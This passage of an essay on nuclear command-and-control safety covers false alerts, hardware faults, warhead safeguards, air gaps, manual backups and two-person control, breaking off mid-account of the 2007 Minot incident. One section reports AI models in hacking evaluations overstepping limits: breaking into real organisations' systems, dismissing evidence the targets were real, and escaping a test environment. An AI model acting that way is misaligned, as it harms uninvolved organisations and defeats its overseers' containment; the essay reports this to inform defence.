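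On 9 November 1979, staff were testing software on the same system that handled live warnings. A simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which at the time ran the bombers and land-based missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data lasted three minutes, and it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that there was no attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard.

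NORAD officers thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false, according to the records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). General James Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that tests had failed to reproduce the fault behind the warning, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Borning's explanation (a careless operator) and Davis's (a software glitch) are therefore both guesses.

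The immediate danger behind the false alert was the upgrade, because NORAD was developing new software on a system it could not take out of service. Worn equipment played no known part. NORAD staff had asked for a separate test computer, but officials refused for "lack of funds". After the false alert, the government paid $16 million for a separate test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain.

This gives some support to people who would rather leave old systems alone, since a system that nobody changes cannot fail in this way. But NORAD could not have left its older computers alone for long. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) reports that officials knew when they installed the first ones in 1966 that growing demands would soon exceed their capacity. The solution was to separate testing from live warning, which required new computers. A government that adds AI to a warning centre will face the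 same risk while it tests the software, whether the surrounding equipment is old or new.

### The chip of June 1980

SAC's display showed two missiles from submarines at 2:26 in the morning of 3 June 1980, and more of them eighteen seconds later. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff could see no launches, and sent bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution. The display cleared. It then showed land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and the Pentagon's display began to show submarine missiles as well. Hart and Goldwater report that within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

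- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not build up in the way a real attack would.
- Different command posts were getting different numbers.

The first reason was the layout of the network. SAC and the Pentagon received data on submarine-launched missiles directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, so a fault at NORAD could corrupt one route and leave the other intact. In terms of the two-officer calculation, the routes shared few errors.

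At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, the system again gave false warnings of a missile attack, and SAC sent its crews back to their aircraft. NORAD had been running the system in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. Investigators found that a 46-cent chip had changed some of the zeros in the missile counts of NORAD's test messages to twos.

The engineering evidence that old age caused this failure is weak, although the National Security Archive refers to "worn out" chips. Investigators found tarnish on the chip's pins, which might have pointed to ageing, but four separate analyses, including one by Texas Instruments, concluded that the tarnish had not contributed to the failure. In July Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

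Even a new chip would not have fixed the worst mistakes. NORAD routinely sent a blank attack warning as a test, so a small error in the wrong place could make the test look like a real warning. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the messages that were alarming the recipients. NORAD changed the test message to an ordinary communications check, added the display, and had software compare outgoing messages with the original data. SAC told its duty officers that, in most conditions, they should check NORAD's warnings against the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

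GAO attributed the failures of both years to faulty procedures and poor software checks. It found no link between the failures and the rules for buying computers, which Hart and Goldwater disliked because the rules made equipment obsolete before anyone used it. Four years later, GAO (1985) still found incompatible computers in the warning system and no uninterruptible power supply at the command centre. Obsolescence seriously weakened the system, particularly its ability to keep working in a crisis, but there is little sign that it caused the false alarms.

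People made the decisive judgements in both 1979 and 1980, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov would in 1983. They had far more practice than Bainbridge's bored plant operators. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked because people had corrected the machines. But they worried about the air of confusion on 3 June after everyone had agreed that the data were false, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data.

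### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, five launch control centres at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with their 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force. Investigators found that someone had replaced a circuit card in a missile computer system and left it an eighth of an inch short of fully seated in its slot, according to Robert Burns's Associated Press report *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* (2013).

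Launch centres regularly send each missile an electronic query about its condition. The loose card disrupted the timing of this traffic, and the messages blocked one another. An Air Force spokesman, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, compared the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie channel. Crews diagnosed and isolated the fault in nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), or 46, according to *Command Closes In On Root Cause of October Nuke Incident* (Roosevelt). They then moved control of all 50 missiles to a single centre, which would normally control ten.

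The Air Force said that other command systems remained available and that the missiles could still have carried out a wartime order. If so, the Air Force mainly lost its routine ability to monitor the missiles, and the chance that they would fail to act on an order rose much less than one might assume from the 50 missiles affected. The investigation behind that assurance has not been made public in full.

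Age contributed only indirectly. The card was a replacement that someone had fitted incorrectly, but old electronics need more repairs, and each repair is another chance to introduce a fault. More troubling, the same thing had happened in 1998. The Air Force only partly adopted the recommendations investigators made then, and the lesson did not become part of everyone's routine. One remedy was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after changing any of them, to see whether one stuck out. The 2010 investigators thought this check might have prevented the incident.

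### The Titan II at Damascus

Old weapons can do much more direct harm than old message systems. The Titan II, deployed from 1963, was the largest US land-based missile and carried a nine-megaton warhead. It ran on two liquids, a fuel and an oxidiser, that ignite when they touch. Storing them inside the missile let crews launch within about a minute but also meant a leak could destroy the silo. The newer Minuteman used solid fuel, so it did not have this hazard.

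On the evening of 18 September 1980, two airmen were working on a Titan II missile in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas. One was using a ratchet instead of the torque wrench that a recent rule required. Its heavy socket came off, fell about 80 feet, bounced, and punched a hole in the fuel tank. Vapour filled the silo and alarms went off, so the crew knew within minutes that something was badly wrong, but nobody could stop the leak. As the fuel drained, the pressure in the lower tank dropped, and engineers feared that the missile would collapse and the fuel and oxidiser would mix.

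The missile exploded at about three in the morning, more than eight hours after the socket fell. The blast killed Senior Airman David Livingston, injured 21 other people and threw off the silo's 740-ton door. The warhead landed outside the silo without detonating or releasing radioactive material.

The journalist Eric Schlosser reconstructed the accident in his book *Command and Control* (2013). It began with a dropped tool and could have happened as easily to a new missile as to one 17 years old. The deadliest Titan II accident came much earlier, in August 1965, when a fire killed 53 workers who were modifying a nearly new silo in the same state. The persistent danger was the design, and keeping the Titan II in service after solid-fuel missiles had been proven meant that crews spent more years working beside a tank that a falling socket could pierce. Manual skill would not have removed that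 hazard, and manual work set off the accident Schlosser describes.

### Peurifoy and the older warheads

The safety devices in the warhead at Damascus were from an earlier generation than those that engineers developed in the 1970s at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. Bob Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, read the accident records, and came to doubt that many weapons in service would be safe in a crash or a fire.

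To set off a warhead, an electrical unit called the firing set sends a strong pulse to detonators around a shell of high explosive. The detonators must fire almost together for the explosive to squeeze the nuclear core evenly. Older designs relied on open switches to keep electricity from reaching the firing set. A crash can crush a switch, and a fire can let current bypass it. Stan Spray, another Sandia engineer, demonstrated the fire danger to officials with a scorched circuit board that had been an insulator when new but conducted electricity where it was charred.

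As a B-52 bomber broke apart and crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps of a normal release. A Sandia review later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

Sandia's answer was a set of devices called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, with three main features:

- A barrier encloses the parts that can fire the warhead and keeps stray electricity out.
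- Strong links are tough switches that form the only way through the barrier. One closes only after it receives a long, specific pattern of pulses, which a person's deliberate act of arming sets in motion and which stray current is extremely unlikely to imitate. Another typically responds only to the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration.
- A weak link is a part that the warhead needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor, which fails at a lower temperature than the strong links can survive.

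A fire would have burned every switch of the old kind, so adding a third or fourth would not have prevented this common-cause failure. The designers instead controlled the order in which the warhead's parts fail. In a fire, its locks give way only after it can no longer detonate.

Strong links are modern but quite simple electromechanical devices that need no software to decide whether an accident is happening. People often credit old technology with this kind of simplicity, but engineers had to add strong links to the stockpile as new equipment. They make the "always" side of the always/never problem harder, because each strong link must also work when a president has given a valid order.

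Since 1968 the Pentagon had required that new warheads have less than one chance in a million of detonating in an accident, but thousands of existing weapons had been built before modern safety devices were developed. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, sent the government a letter that Peurifoy had helped prepare, urging it to fit these devices to older bombs and warheads or retire them. The first weapons with the new devices entered service in 1977. The armed forces were slow to act on the older ones because retrofits took money from new weapons, the existing weapons had never detonated by accident, and each would eventually be replaced.

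The hazard remained. On 15 September 1980, three days before the Damascus leak, a B-52 with nuclear weapons aboard caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. It burned for about three hours while a strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons, which lacked the new devices. In June 1990 Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, ordered one of the missile types involved removed from bombers on alert. That December, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, a panel of physicists under Sidney Drell told Congress that only a little over half of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system.

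A rough calculation with invented inputs illustrates the risk of such a delay. Suppose a country keeps 1,000 old warheads for 16 years after learning how to fix them, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of being in a severe crash or fire. The expected number of such accidents is 0.16. If an old warhead would detonate in one of every thousand, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion during the delay is about one in 6,000. With devices that meet the one-in-a-million standard, the chance over the same period is about one in six million. Nobody knows the true figure for the older warheads, which was much of what worried Peurifoy. The risk grows with every year of delay, even if the weapons do not deteriorate.

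### Which hazards age changed

Intrusion is the hazard that the computers' age most plausibly reduced, although SACCS seems to have been protected mostly by its lack of an internet-type connection. Even so, intruders have reached isolated systems elsewhere. Avoiding upgrades can prevent some false warnings, as the events of 1979 suggest, but only while the old computers can still do the job.

As SACCS aged, its equipment became more likely to fail because parts and repairers were scarce and it needed repairs more often. Whether this affected actual orders is uncertain because SACCS has backups. The evidence on accidental detonation is much clearer. Older warheads lacked protection that engineers had already invented, and their age did not make them safer in any other way. "Old is safer" is therefore a poor rule for a nuclear force as a whole, even if it has some merit for one of its message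 systems.

Secrecy limits all of these judgements, probably unevenly. The Air Force has reason to publicise an old system's resistance to hacking, and an intruder in SACCS would have reason to stay quiet. Rossi and a senior colleague declined to discuss the replacement with Insinna. Officials have blacked out much of Brown's correspondence with Carter about the false alerts, and details of a third alert, on 28 May 1980, took decades to emerge. The network study that Weinstein cited in 2014 is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the study included a test of the old equipment against a capable attacker or simply noted that the equipment was not connected to the Internet.

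## Air gaps and manual backups

Isolation probably protected the floppy-disk messaging system more than its age did. But an air gap blocks only attacks that need a live connection, and every working system has to take in something from outside.

### What crosses an air gap

An attacker with a network connection can work from another country, see what each attempt achieves, and try again. An air gap removes these advantages. Harmful code has to get in by another route and then run without further instructions. An air gap also protects against some accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and a computer with no outside connection would not have received it.

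A gap is no help against a system's own errors, such as the moonrise false alarm of 1960, and some things still have to cross it:

| What crosses | Why the owner allows it |
|---|---|
| Removable media, such as flash drives and discs | They carry patches, backups and data |
| Maintenance equipment | Technicians connect it to diagnose faults |
| Supplied parts | Worn components need replacing |
| Software updates | They correct faults and add functions |
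| People | Someone has to operate and repair the system |

*Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on protecting industrial plants, also describes connections that undermine an air gap altogether, such as a link through a firewall to the office network or remote access for a vendor's engineers. Trying to isolate a plant is still worthwhile, according to the chapter, if it leaves attackers fewer ways in. Radio and radar receivers can also be ways in, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Nuclear forces can't close that route completely, because they have to be able to receive orders.

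### The 2008 infection and Stuxnet

In 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, got into US Central Command's networks, including classified ones with no direct link to the Internet. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed two years later that it had started with an infected flash drive in a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called it the most significant breach of American military computers up to that time. The clean-up took about fourteen months. The Pentagon banned removable drives in November 2008 and partly lifted the ban in 2010.

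People used flash drives to move files between networks, so the separation depended on the daily habits of thousands of users. It still had some value, because the worm needed to contact outside computers for instructions, and analysts reportedly found it when they noticed its signals on a classified network. There is no public evidence that the attackers got classified files out. The infection was at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, so it is weak evidence about nuclear networks, which may have had stricter rules.

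Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was a more ambitious attack. It damaged fast-spinning centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant, where the control system had no Internet connection. News reports attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The code probably came in on removable drives or contractors' equipment. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens displayed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about a thousand machines.

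Stuxnet showed that a state with enough money and patience can damage equipment behind an air gap without the operators noticing, but not that less capable attackers can. The attackers needed several software flaws that were not publicly known, detailed knowledge of the plant, and code that could work without supervision. The code also spread far beyond Natanz, which is how researchers found it.

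The operators' main problem was that they got their information about the centrifuges from the same system that ran them. A simple speed gauge wired directly to a centrifuge might have exposed the attack, so the case doesn't favour old computers over new ones either. A ban on flash drives would not have closed every route of attack. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, noted in *Why Digital Systems Weaken Resilience and 6 Steps to Offset That* (2015) that before Stuxnet, Iran had bought sabotaged frequency converters, which control the speed of motors.

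### The record in American weapons

For its 2018 report, GAO reviewed cybersecurity tests of weapons the Pentagon was developing between 2012 and 2017. In nearly every programme, testers found flaws that could stop the weapon from doing its job. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another team found that a programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws from its previous test. One weapon kept out remote intruders but not insiders or people who could physically reach it, which is about as much protection as a good air gap would provide.

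GAO did not name the weapons or compare isolated ones with connected ones, so we can't learn from its report how much protection an air gap provides. Some programme officials complained that testers got more information and access than a real attacker would have. Test organisations replied that a real attacker could spend months or years on a target, while most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks. The testers also used fairly simple methods, so a major power could probably do more.

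The Pentagon paid little attention to the cybersecurity of weapons until about 2014, and GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had an entire generation of weapons with inadequate protection. Connecting a secure new system to one of these older weapons would put the new system at risk. Even without a connection, an attack on an old system could cause a new system that depends on it to fail in its mission.

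The follow-up, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found more testing and better access to experts, but three of the five programmes it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. GAO recommended that the services write guidance on setting these requirements in contracts. The Army did so in 2022. Navy officials said in May 2026 that they expected to finish theirs, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028. Testing may be getting weaker. Legis1 reports that in June 2026 GAO found that staff cuts had limited the Pentagon office overseeing weapons tests, which had 173 programmes on its list in 2025.

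### What isolation costs

Isolating a system makes its software slower to fix. Officials at one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some weapons had to return to particular locations to be patched. An air gap adds to the delay because someone has to carry each patch in and check it on the way.

An example with invented numbers illustrates when slow patching outweighs the protection of isolation. Suppose attackers learn of new flaws at the same rate in two copies of a system, one connected and one isolated. If the owner patches the connected copy after three weeks and the isolated copy after 26, the isolated copy will have nearly nine times as many unpatched flaws. Isolation is then safer only if it makes an attacker at least nine times less likely to reach the system. The example leaves out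 flaws that only the attacker knows about, which favour isolation because patching can't fix them.

Isolating a machine also makes it harder to monitor. Specialists can watch thousands of connected machines from one place, but an isolated machine's activity records stay on that machine until someone collects them. In the tests that GAO reviewed, even available records often went unread. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected. Another forced a system to restart, but its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. A third set off an intrusion alarm, which the operators ignored because it was always red.

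Isolated systems also work with older data. If someone brings in a new list of satellites or planned rocket launches once a week, the list will be three and a half days out of date on average. More frequent deliveries would keep it fresher, but each one crosses the gap again. Old information can contribute to a false warning. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile because Norway's advance notice had not reached them. An air gap did not cause that failure, but it would add a step to delivering such a notice.

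False confidence is the hardest drawback to measure. Several officials told GAO that their weapons were more secure than other systems and typically had no direct Internet connection. Others were confident in untested systems, or offered a list of security controls instead of test results. Yet a single cable or changed setting can connect an isolated system without anyone noticing.

### Isolation that nobody checked

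In 2026, a misconfiguration left machines online during tests of how well AI models from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, could hack. Each test gave a model a fictional target to break into and stated that the model had no Internet access. In four incidents, models broke into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

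The earliest incident took place in January. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew about the open connection until July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the January incident, which it found in August. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

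Because Anthropic believed the tests were isolated, it also ran the models without the safeguards on its public products, a practice it considers safe only if a test is properly contained. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and took reckless steps to complete the task. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

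These machines were isolated by their settings rather than physically disconnected, so they were not strictly air-gapped. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. A physical gap would have been much harder to cross in either case. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but it regards secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers of defence.

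Armed forces that run AI tools on classified data should take the same precautions. They should regularly have someone try to get out of the supposedly closed network, and their other safeguards should be sufficient even if the attempt succeeds.

### Old code and AI

Part of the case for keeping computers from the 1970s has been that few people know how to attack them. AI may now supply some of that expertise. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

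Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos was around seven months ahead of the trend on about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to build attacks. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 262 percent above their 2025 level in May, but the organisations were also spending much more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

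In one of Epoch AI's examples, Mythos Preview found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, so years of use do not show that a program is free of exploitable flaws. But in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that many people and several AI tools had already inspected, it found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Repeated inspection seems to protect code better than age does, and secret military code may be decades old but have had few inspectors.

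This evidence is indirect, because Epoch AI's benchmarks cover modern software. An attacker would still need a copy of the old program or a similar machine to practise on, and AI does not make either much easier to get. The attacker would also still have to get across any air gap. Obscurity probably protects an old system less than it used to, and that protection could disappear quickly if the system's code leaked.

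Defenders can use the same models to inspect old code, but they still need people who can correct it and test the result. Epoch AI expects owners will have to patch their software much faster once such models are widely available. In the earlier comparison, a general increase in known flaws would raise the risk to both copies equally. But if AI helped the owner patch the connected copy in three days, while the isolated copy still took 26 weeks, the isolated copy would have about 60 times as many open flaws as the connected one, rather than nine times as many. AI therefore makes it more important both to keep attackers out and to maintain the software behind an air gap.

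### Danzig's stripped-down systems

A designer can also reduce the number of flaws by having less software. In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, Danzig (2014) urged the American government to do this for its critical systems. He called it a "strategy of abnegation", according to FCW's *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security* (2014). A critical system should have only the computing it needs for its core mission, even if that means giving up some speed, efficiency or capability. His example of excess was the office printer, which may also fax, scan and communicate with other devices over connections that many users don't know about.

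Removing a function removes its flaws, including undiscovered ones, and may also remove a connection. A stripped-down system can be new, as can the simple designs that Leveson and colleagues prefer.

Danzig worried about failures to act as well as intrusions. He wrote that cyber weakness must never leave the United States unwilling to make a fundamental national security decision or unable to carry it out, as Castelli (2014) reported in *White House urged to articulate new standard for vital cybersecurity*. In his 2015 slides, Danzig added that digital systems give previously independent processes a common point of failure. In the two-officer calculation, this raises the share of errors that affect both officers. He suggested separate systems, varied software, and some analogue devices and human checks outside the main network.

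In an interview (Walsh, 2015), Danzig recommended running operations digitally but keeping at least part of the safety system analogue, so that an attacker could not control both the equipment and what its operators see. Natanz lacked this protection. He also suggested involving a person when something unusual happens, such as when a system that issues passwords suddenly gets ten times the normal number of requests. Danzig did not expect analogue devices to keep intruders out, or recommend them for protecting secrets. He thought that a committed attacker with large resources could get around all of these measures, but that doing so would take more resources and might be more visible.

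Deciding what the core mission requires is difficult. A warning officer might consider an AI summary essential because a president has so little time, while a security engineer might see it as a convenience that adds a lot of code. Designers could settle this by running exercises with and without the summary and comparing the officers' mistakes. If the officers do equally well without it, the software is probably not worth the risk. But designers can also remove too much. Danzig accepted that digital systems can improve resilience by showing people what is happening and helping them diagnose faults.

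### Ukraine's grid and the value of practice

The best evidence for manual backup comes from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. On 23 December, intruders in the networks of three electricity companies opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They also erased files on control computers and disabled the equipment that linked control rooms to substations, so operators could not reclose the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. Customers had power again within about six hours, although the companies had to run parts of the grid without full automatic control for months.

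The breakers had physical controls that the intruders could not reach through the network, and the companies had crews who knew how to use them. A modern grid could have both. It also mattered that a few hours without power was harmful but not catastrophic.

Attackers can also plan for manual recovery. A year later, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, and operators again restored it by hand. The security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective devices so that equipment might be damaged when operators switched the power back on, but that part of the attack failed.

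In December 2019 the US Congress enacted Senator Risch's bill on analogue and manual controls as part of the annual defence authorisation act. It set up a two-year programme in which national laboratories and volunteer companies would study such controls, but did not require anyone to install them. The law shows that Congress took the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the idea works. The armed forces have a direct interest in whether it does. Danzig told Walsh that military bases have generators for the very short term but would face serious logistical problems if the civilian grid went down.

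Ukraine's experience supports having a manual backup, which is different from relying on an old primary system. Suppose a modern network fails to deliver one valid order in 1,000, and its manual backup fails one time in 20. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 20,000 orders. An old system used alone that failed once in 200 orders would fail a tenth as often as the manual backup, but 100 times as often as the modern network and backup together. A mediocre backup can therefore be very valuable, provided that whatever disables the network does not also disable the backup.

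A backup that offers another way to send orders mainly prevents failures to act. Someone could also use it to send a false order, so it needs the same codes and checks as the main system. To prevent false actions, a designer would instead require the manual equipment and the computer to agree before the system acts. Like requiring two officers to approve an order, this makes false actions less likely but failures to act more likely.

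People also have to practise with a backup, especially as manual skill fades when a machine usually does the work. In 2009 a sensor fault on Air France flight 447 switched off the autopilot and unexpectedly left a junior pilot in full manual control. The pilot pulled up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died, as Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) recounts. The aircraft had a manual mode, but the crew were not ready to use it. A navy could also keep manual controls on a ship but have nobody free to operate them. GAO notes that the US Navy has tried for decades to reduce crew sizes, partly on the assumption that machines could take over some manual tasks.

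A realistic exercise would disable the main system without warning, ideally at night, and time how long the crew took to notice, switch over and finish the job. Noticing may be the hardest step. A power cut is obvious, but operators whose screens show false normal readings have no reason to switch over. The backup therefore needs its own source of information. It also has to be fast enough for the task. Ukraine's crews had time to drive to their substations, but a warning officer with only a few minutes needs a manual display already running beside the computer.

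## Two-person control in nuclear forces

Nuclear forces use two-person control to guard against the people authorized to use a machine, since an air gap only keeps outsiders away. Armed forces have kept this manual step for six decades while their computers changed, so it has a longer record than most forms of de-automation.

### From bank vaults to missile silos

Divided keys are older than nuclear weapons. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, describes a British railway company that was shipping gold to France in 1855. The safes had two locks, and the company kept one key in London and the other at the port so that nobody on the train could open them. But the company did not control who could reach the keys, and thieves copied both. They got a wax impression of one from an employee and found the other in an unlocked cupboard.

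Nuclear planners considered the risk of inadvertent launch before the first Minuteman missiles went on alert in 1962. Papers from August 1961 in the *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016) refer to a study of how to protect the Minuteman against it.

At first the rule mainly required two people to be present. A 1979 report for the US Navy, which Pedersen cites, simply listed a "two-man rule" for access to nuclear material. Since at least 1993, Air Force instructions have also required each person to be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act, which someone who does not understand the technician's work cannot do.

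The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each member of a two-person team to know the task's safety requirements, to be trained and assigned to do it, and to be certified under a programme that screens people for reliability. Each must act immediately to stop a wrong procedure. A violation occurs when a lone person could have tampered with a weapon or critical component, even if that person did nothing. Losing sight of each other for a moment is not a violation if neither person could have done any harm.

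The Air Force also bars people cleared to see one category of information about weapons' weaknesses from serving on a team with access to a weapon. Two people who both hold only interim certificates may not form a team, and a guard at the entrance does not count as the second person for someone inside.

These rules cannot stop two people who agree to break them or are forced to. In 2004, robbers took hostage relatives of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast. Both officials had keys to the vault, and together they let the robbers take £26.5 million. Coercion was a common-cause failure here, since one threat defeated both safeguards. Screening can exclude people with debts or criminal connections, but it offers little protection against threats to an official's relatives.

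### A Minuteman launch

Two officers staff each underground launch centre, and five centres share a squadron of 50 missiles. A launch would go roughly as follows:

1. The coded order arrives, and the crew checks it against the sealed codes. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), both officers must authenticate it before they send any command to the missiles.
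2. They take two launch keys from a locked steel box. Traditionally the box has had two padlocks, and each officer has known the combination of only one.
3. They enter the number of the war plan, which selects one of the targets already stored in each missile, and an unlock code that came with the order. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, explains that a missile will not accept a launch command until this code has enabled it.
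4. They turn their keys together. The National Park Service, which runs a former launch centre in South Dakota as a museum, gives the distance between the switches there as 12 feet, too far for one person to reach both.
5. This counts as one vote. When a second launch centre also votes, the missiles go.

A squadron can launch if two of its five two-officer crews vote to do so, so six of the ten officers could refuse without preventing a launch, as Knight-Boyle points out. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must therefore immediately send an inhibit command to stop it, rather than just withhold its vote.

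A single vote can also launch the missiles, but only after a delay. The Air Force allows this so that one centre can still carry out a valid order if an attack destroys the other four. The vote starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another crew has stopped them. Current rules set the timer to at least 30 minutes to give the other crews time to notice.

This arrangement eases the always/never problem by reducing both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. At the earlier illustrative error rate of one in a hundred, adding a second officer cut wrong approvals but nearly doubled wrong refusals. If the timer is ignored and five such crews vote and err independently, the chance that at least two wrongly approve is about one in ten million, and the chance that at least four wrongly refuse a valid order is less than one in a million. The calculation does not apply to a false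 order that carries genuine codes, because all five crews would receive the same message and have the same reason to believe it.

One crew member at a time may sleep, so the second officer is less watchful than the rule's name suggests. Both must stay awake in certain circumstances, such as when the container of authentication codes is unlocked, a visitor is present, the blast door is not secured, or someone may have compromised the codes. At other times, protection comes from locks, tamper-evident seals that a two-person team inspects at each crew change, and the other launch centres.

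The Air Force requires at least two centres to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. If only one can, its crew must normally remove the launch codes from their equipment, or a team must go to the silos and lock the safety switches by hand. In a severe crisis the Air Force can restore a lone centre's ability to launch, but it then puts two crews of two officers there, and both crews must authenticate the order.

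### Coded locks

Before weapons had coded locks, crews who conspired to launch already had everything they needed to do so. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock on a weapon that blocks arming or firing until someone enters the right code. If a higher level of command holds the code, the people beside the weapon cannot arm or fire it, even if they all agree to. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, proposed such locks.

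President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO in June 1962. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes in an attached paper:

- to stop a single psychotic individual;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat;
- to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

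Two-person control serves the first purpose quite well, but has little to offer against the last.

Engineers combined the two ideas by splitting the codes. According to a 1973 Sandia report that Pedersen describes, one early lock had five digits. One person set the first two, another set the last two, and both knew the middle digit. An outsider would have to try up to 100,000 combinations, but either insider would have to try only up to 100, which would take no more than 50 minutes at half a minute per attempt. Splitting a code therefore works only if someone would notice the repeated attempts or the lock stops accepting them. Later PALs shut themselves down after too many wrong entries.

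Any lock on a nuclear weapon can be bypassed given enough time. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and Blair writes that the government assesses how long each type of lock would take to get around. A permissive action link (PAL) gives guards time to recover a stolen weapon, so it is less useful if nobody knows the weapon is missing.

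The armed forces did not use coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), on all nuclear weapons. Blair recounts that bombs in storage had working PALs, but crews cleared them when loading the bombs onto alert bombers and relied on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. Missile submarines had no PALs as late as 1987. The Navy went without them because it considered an unauthorised launch very unlikely, given how many of the crew had to take part, and because an order from outside might not get through in a war. Knight-Boyle reports that submarine crews kept some physical ability to launch without outside codes until 1997.

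### The dispute over the zeros

Accounts differ on whether the Minuteman's lock was ever merely a formality. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock codes to eight zeros because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised launch. He recalled that crews following the launch checklist had to make sure the dials on the panel all showed zero. In his account, the command introduced real codes only in 1977.

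In a written reply to Congress, which *Foreign Policy* reported in January 2014, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Neither side has published a checklist or technical order from the period that would settle the matter.

In his review of the same year, Blair makes the slightly different claim that crews needed no unlock code at all before 1977. This claim matters more for safety. A lock set to a number everyone knows protects no better than one that is switched off, and the Air Force's denial about eight zeros does not by itself show that crews needed a secret code from higher up. Blair had used the equipment, which makes his account more credible, but he was relying on memory decades later. The lock plausibly gave little protection in its early years, though the public evidence does not prove it.

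If Blair is right, for years the two-person rule and the votes of other crews were the main barrier to an unauthorised launch. His account also shows how easily an organisation could disable a safeguard without removing it, so that an inspector who checked only that the panel was installed would have found nothing wrong.

### Six missiles from Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, six under each wing. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and meant to fly them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with dummy warheads, but the six under one wing had nuclear warheads.

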